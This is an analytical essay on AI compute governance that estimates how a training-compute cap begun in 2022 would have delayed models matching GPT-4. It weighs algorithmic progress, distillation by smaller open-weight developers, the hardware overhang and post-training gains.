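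## What the frontier would look like had compute been capped since 2022

The training-compute cap in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* starts at 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022 and rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Nobody enforced it, but developers have since released models trained with little enough compute to comply. These models' scores can be compared with what the first two views imply would have happened if every developer had followed the cap.

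### When a capped developer would have matched GPT-4

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.32 OOM above the starting ceiling. If only physical operations count, and the ceiling rises 0.2 OOM per year, a run of that size would become legal after 1.32 ÷ 0.2 = 6.6 years, in August 2028. The post gave March 2029 because it used a higher estimate, 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. A run of that size would become legal in mid-2035.

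Those dates are when the cap permits a given number of operations, but a capped developer with better methods would reach GPT-4's capability sooner. If methods improve threefold a year (0.48 OOM) regardless of compute, as in the second view, the effective compute of the largest legal run grows by 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 OOM a year and reaches GPT-4's level after 1.32 ÷ 0.68 = 1.9 years, around the end of 2023.

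On the first view, a cap that also covered experiments would slow the search for methods. The cap cuts growth in physical compute from 0.7 to 0.2 OOM a year. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, it falls to 0.48 × (0.2 ÷ 0.7) = 0.14 OOM a year. Effective compute then grows by 0.34 OOM a year and reaches GPT-4's level after 3.9 years, around the end of 2025.

Both calculations assume that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the methods of January 2022, which can't be right because OpenAI released it 14 months later. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same calculation would imply that a capped developer matched GPT-4 in February 2023, before OpenAI released it.

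Starting from GPT-4's release avoids this problem. The ceiling was then 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth of GPT-4's compute. A capped developer with equally good methods would have needed until October 2024 to make up the 1.08 OOM difference at 0.68 OOM a year. If the cap had been slowing algorithmic progress since 2022, the developer would also have been 0.41 OOM behind in methods and would not have caught up until August 2027.

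| Methods under the ceiling | Growth of effective compute | GPT-4's level, if it used the methods of January 2022 | GPT-4's level, if it used the methods of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement by anyone | 0.20 OOM a year | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| Improve 3 times a year | 0.68 OOM a year | December 2023 | October 2024 |
| Slow in proportion to compute | 0.34 OOM a year | December 2025 | August 2027 |

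How much the cap slows algorithmic progress changes the date by two to three years, more than the other uncertain inputs. Using the post's higher estimate of GPT-4's compute adds seven months to the date in the first row and two months to the date in the second. If compute would have grown by 0.5 OOM a year without a cap, which is the post's rate for that period, the cap slows algorithmic progress less and the December 2025 date becomes May 2025.

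The earliest date in the table is hard to believe. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Developers without a compute cap didn't surpass GPT-4 until about March 2024, so a developer limited to a tenth of GPT-4's compute is unlikely to have matched it by the end of 2023.

### Models small enough to comply

Several models of 2025 and 2026 were under the ceiling when they came out, by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute:

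| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling at release (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for comparison | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
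| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

All five models easily beat GPT-4 with between a fifth and just over a quarter of its compute. By the end of 2025, five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 had also come within a point of Grok 4's score with less than a hundredth of its compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 would have complied with a cap measured in operations, which would prohibit a training run the size of Grok 4's until 2035.

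These models comply only if the rule counts physical operations. The post's "effective training footprint" also counts gains from better methods. If methods improved threefold each year since January 2022, that would multiply DeepSeek-R1's footprint by 42 and put it 35 times over the ceiling.

The scores are higher than even the second view would predict. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the best ECI score rose 28 points in 2.7 years. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year over that time, each order of magnitude added about 8.6 points. Kimi K2.5 used 0.28 times GPT-4's physical compute, and if efficiency improved threefold a year, its methods were 23 times as efficient. It therefore had 6.5 times GPT-4's effective compute, or 0.81 orders of magnitude more, and it scored 148 rather than the predicted 133 or so.

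Taken at face value, the small models' scores suggest that a four-year cap would have held back the frontier very little. Kimi K2.5 was five to six points behind GPT-5.2, or about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Even that gap is meaningful, since Epoch AI found when it launched the index that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

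The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, and all five models in the table are open-weight. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes tests of DeepSeek's later V4 model by CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI. The tests showed a larger gap than the ECI does, partly because V4 did badly on one that CAISI keeps private.

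A cap may also limit models' factual knowledge more than their reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the ceiling has allowed since the start of 2024. V4-Pro took about four times as much compute and was a third over the limit when it came out in April 2026. With both at maximum reasoning effort, Flash scored 86.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro and Pro scored 87.5. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Pro did significantly better on tests of factual knowledge. Its developers had expected this because a model with more parameters can retain more of its training data.

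Five months after V4-Pro, DeepSeek had a smaller model that matched it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model scored 74.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 73.5 per cent for V4-Pro's base model, and used 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion.

### Why small models overstate capped progress

Developers built the small models of 2025 and 2026 when large models also existed. Had developers observed a compute cap since 2022, GPT-4 and its successors would not have existed, so no one could have learned from them.

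The most direct form of learning is distillation. Epoch AI explains that a developer can train on a large model's answers, as well as its internal states and the probabilities it gives to each token. Outsiders usually have only the answers, but they collect them on a large scale. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese developers had harvested 16 million exchanges with its models, with MiniMax responsible for about 13 million. In September, Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges. Most of the models in the table are older than these disclosures, so the figures show how common distillation is but not how much it contributed to each model.

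ChinaTalk uses "drafting", a term from cycling, for the savings followers get from distillation, proven methods and cheaper data. IFP estimates that distillation gives Chinese developers about 6.5 months, which equals seven to eight ECI points at the recent pace. That would explain about half of the 15 points by which Kimi K2.5 beat its predicted score. The rest could come from other kinds of drafting, benchmark tuning, or methods improving faster than the estimated threefold a year, which covers only pretraining.

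Some distillation would still be possible under a compute cap. To make V4-Flash, DeepSeek trained specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then merged them into one model that learned from the specialists' corrections. This method doesn't require a teacher model trained with more compute than the cap allows, although the post's rule would count the total operations used for all the component models.

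GPT-4 also showed other companies that customers would pay for such a model. Nobody can say how much investment and research would have happened without it.

### Dividing past progress between compute and algorithms

A more formal approach is to estimate how much past progress came from compute, and then how much would have remained without it. Ho and colleagues made the first estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the improvement each factor brings across every possible order of adding the factors. Compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in predicting text, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

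Better methods accounted for 41 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7 per cent between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no sign that innovation had slowed, and thought it more likely that companies had started to increase compute much faster.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* made a similar division for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, relating the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro to training compute, release period and developer. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by about 2.2. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, so the researchers expect progress there to slow significantly if compute growth slows. But better methods reduced the compute that the major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score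 by a factor of 50.

These percentages depend on how much each factor changed. In that study, frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold and shared methods improved 7.5-fold, so compute accounted for 81 per cent of the combined increase on a logarithmic scale. If compute had grown only 2.5-fold, as the ceiling permits in two years, and methods had improved just as much, its share would have been 31 per cent. The 5,000-fold figure also overstates growth at the frontier as a whole, because it is measured from Meta's Llama 2 70B, and OpenAI had released the much larger GPT-4 in the same period.

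Dividing capability gains between compute and methods can mislead even when the division is accurate, because the two interact. Suppose more compute alone would raise a score by 10 points, a new method alone would add nothing because it works only at scale, and the two together would add 30. If compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the method then adds 20. If the method comes first, it adds nothing and compute then adds 30. The Shapley values average these contributions, giving 20 points to compute and 10 to the method. Those 10 points would be the wrong forecast for a world without the extra compute, where the method would have added nothing.

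Such interactions are hard to detect in the historical record because, as Ho and colleagues warn, developers tended to introduce new algorithms and larger training runs at the same time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* goes further and suggests that apparently steady algorithmic progress may mostly reflect steady growth in compute. If so, methods would have improved more slowly under a cap, and the later dates for matching GPT-4 would be more accurate.

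### Unused hardware

The dates above apply only if everyone complies with the cap. But the compute overhang would keep growing while the cap was in force, and a developer could exploit it by violating the cap or as soon as a government repealed the cap.

When xAI released Grok 4, the cap would have limited training runs to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 shows that at least one company had enough hardware for a run 100 times larger. Training compute takes almost three years to grow that much without a cap, but a developer released from the cap could have made the increase in one training run. At the rate Whitfill and colleagues measured, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon roughly eightfold.

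A gap like this between the ceiling and the stock of compute doesn't close by itself. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* argued that compute for machine learning was growing unusually fast only because companies were giving it a larger share of all computing, and that its growth would eventually slow to the pace of hardware improvement. The ceiling rises 0.20 OOM a year, slightly faster than the 0.15 of Moore's law. If the stock of compute had grown only at the pace of Moore's law from 2025, with companies replacing old chips but not adding more, the ceiling would have needed about 40 years to close a hundredfold gap. OpenAI's stock was instead growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which widens the gap by a factor of 1.4 every year.

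The overhang may be smaller than these figures imply, because companies bought many of their chips to train larger models and would have had less reason to buy them under a cap. They would also have needed time to gather the chips in one place and prepare for such a large run, with no recent experience of runs of intermediate size. Even so, the chips used to serve customers and run experiments could make a large jump possible.

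Another commenter thought the overhang was acceptable, because stopping people from exploiting it might be easier than solving the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) in a very short time. A third option was to slow growth at first and then gradually raise the cap to what the hardware allows. All of these options require someone to track large chip clusters as well as training runs, because a regulator who learns of a forbidden run only from the finished model is too late to stop it.

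### The shift of effort to better methods

Developers who couldn't build larger models would also work harder to get more out of the ones they had. They have done this without a cap when it worked better. For example, OpenAI used a smaller training run for GPT-5, which Epoch AI attributes to the better returns from extra post-training and the difficulty of scaling up post-training quickly.

Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) estimates that some improvements made after training are worth a 5-to-20-fold increase in training compute. GPT-4 used twelve times the training compute the cap would have allowed, which is within that range, so these improvements could help a capped developer reach GPT-4's original level. They would not necessarily close the gap to the frontier, because an uncapped developer could use them too.

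Reasoning models are the most important case. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero took so little compute that the cap would not have prevented it. Under a cap, researchers might have turned to this method sooner, or they might have found it later if, as Pachocki's account suggests, it needed a base model about as good as GPT-4.

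A shortage of compute may not make researchers more inventive either. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Anson Ho that developers with little compute have no particular advantage in finding better methods, because those with more can run more experiments. A cap that applied only to training runs would still allow those experiments and would free some researchers to work on them. This would probably have a modest effect on the dates. If methods improved fourfold a year instead of threefold, a capped developer would match GPT-4 in July 2024 instead of October.

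### A cap adopted now

Under the 2022 ceiling, GPT-4 would have been illegal until more than five years after its actual release. A cap that started from today's largest training run would not forbid any existing model, and after a year the largest permitted run would be about a third as large as it would have been without the cap. The historical dates are therefore a poor guide to how long such a cap would delay the next generation of models.

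Under a new cap, smaller developers could also keep distilling existing models. The rapid progress of small models since 2025 is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon other developers might reach today's frontier, but a poor guide to how fast the leaders would move beyond it, because the leaders would have no larger model to distill.

OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a closer parallel. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over three times as much as GPT-4. Over the 29 months between the two models, training compute grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, almost exactly the rate the example cap permits. The ECI rose 24 points in the same period, or about 10 a year.

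The comparison shows that final training runs can grow at the capped rate while capability rises fast, but it does not test a cap. OpenAI trained the larger GPT-4.5 in between and could learn from it, and its compute for research experiments kept growing quickly. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative. Outsiders can't tell how much GPT-4.5 and the extra experiments contributed to GPT-5 unless OpenAI discloses it.
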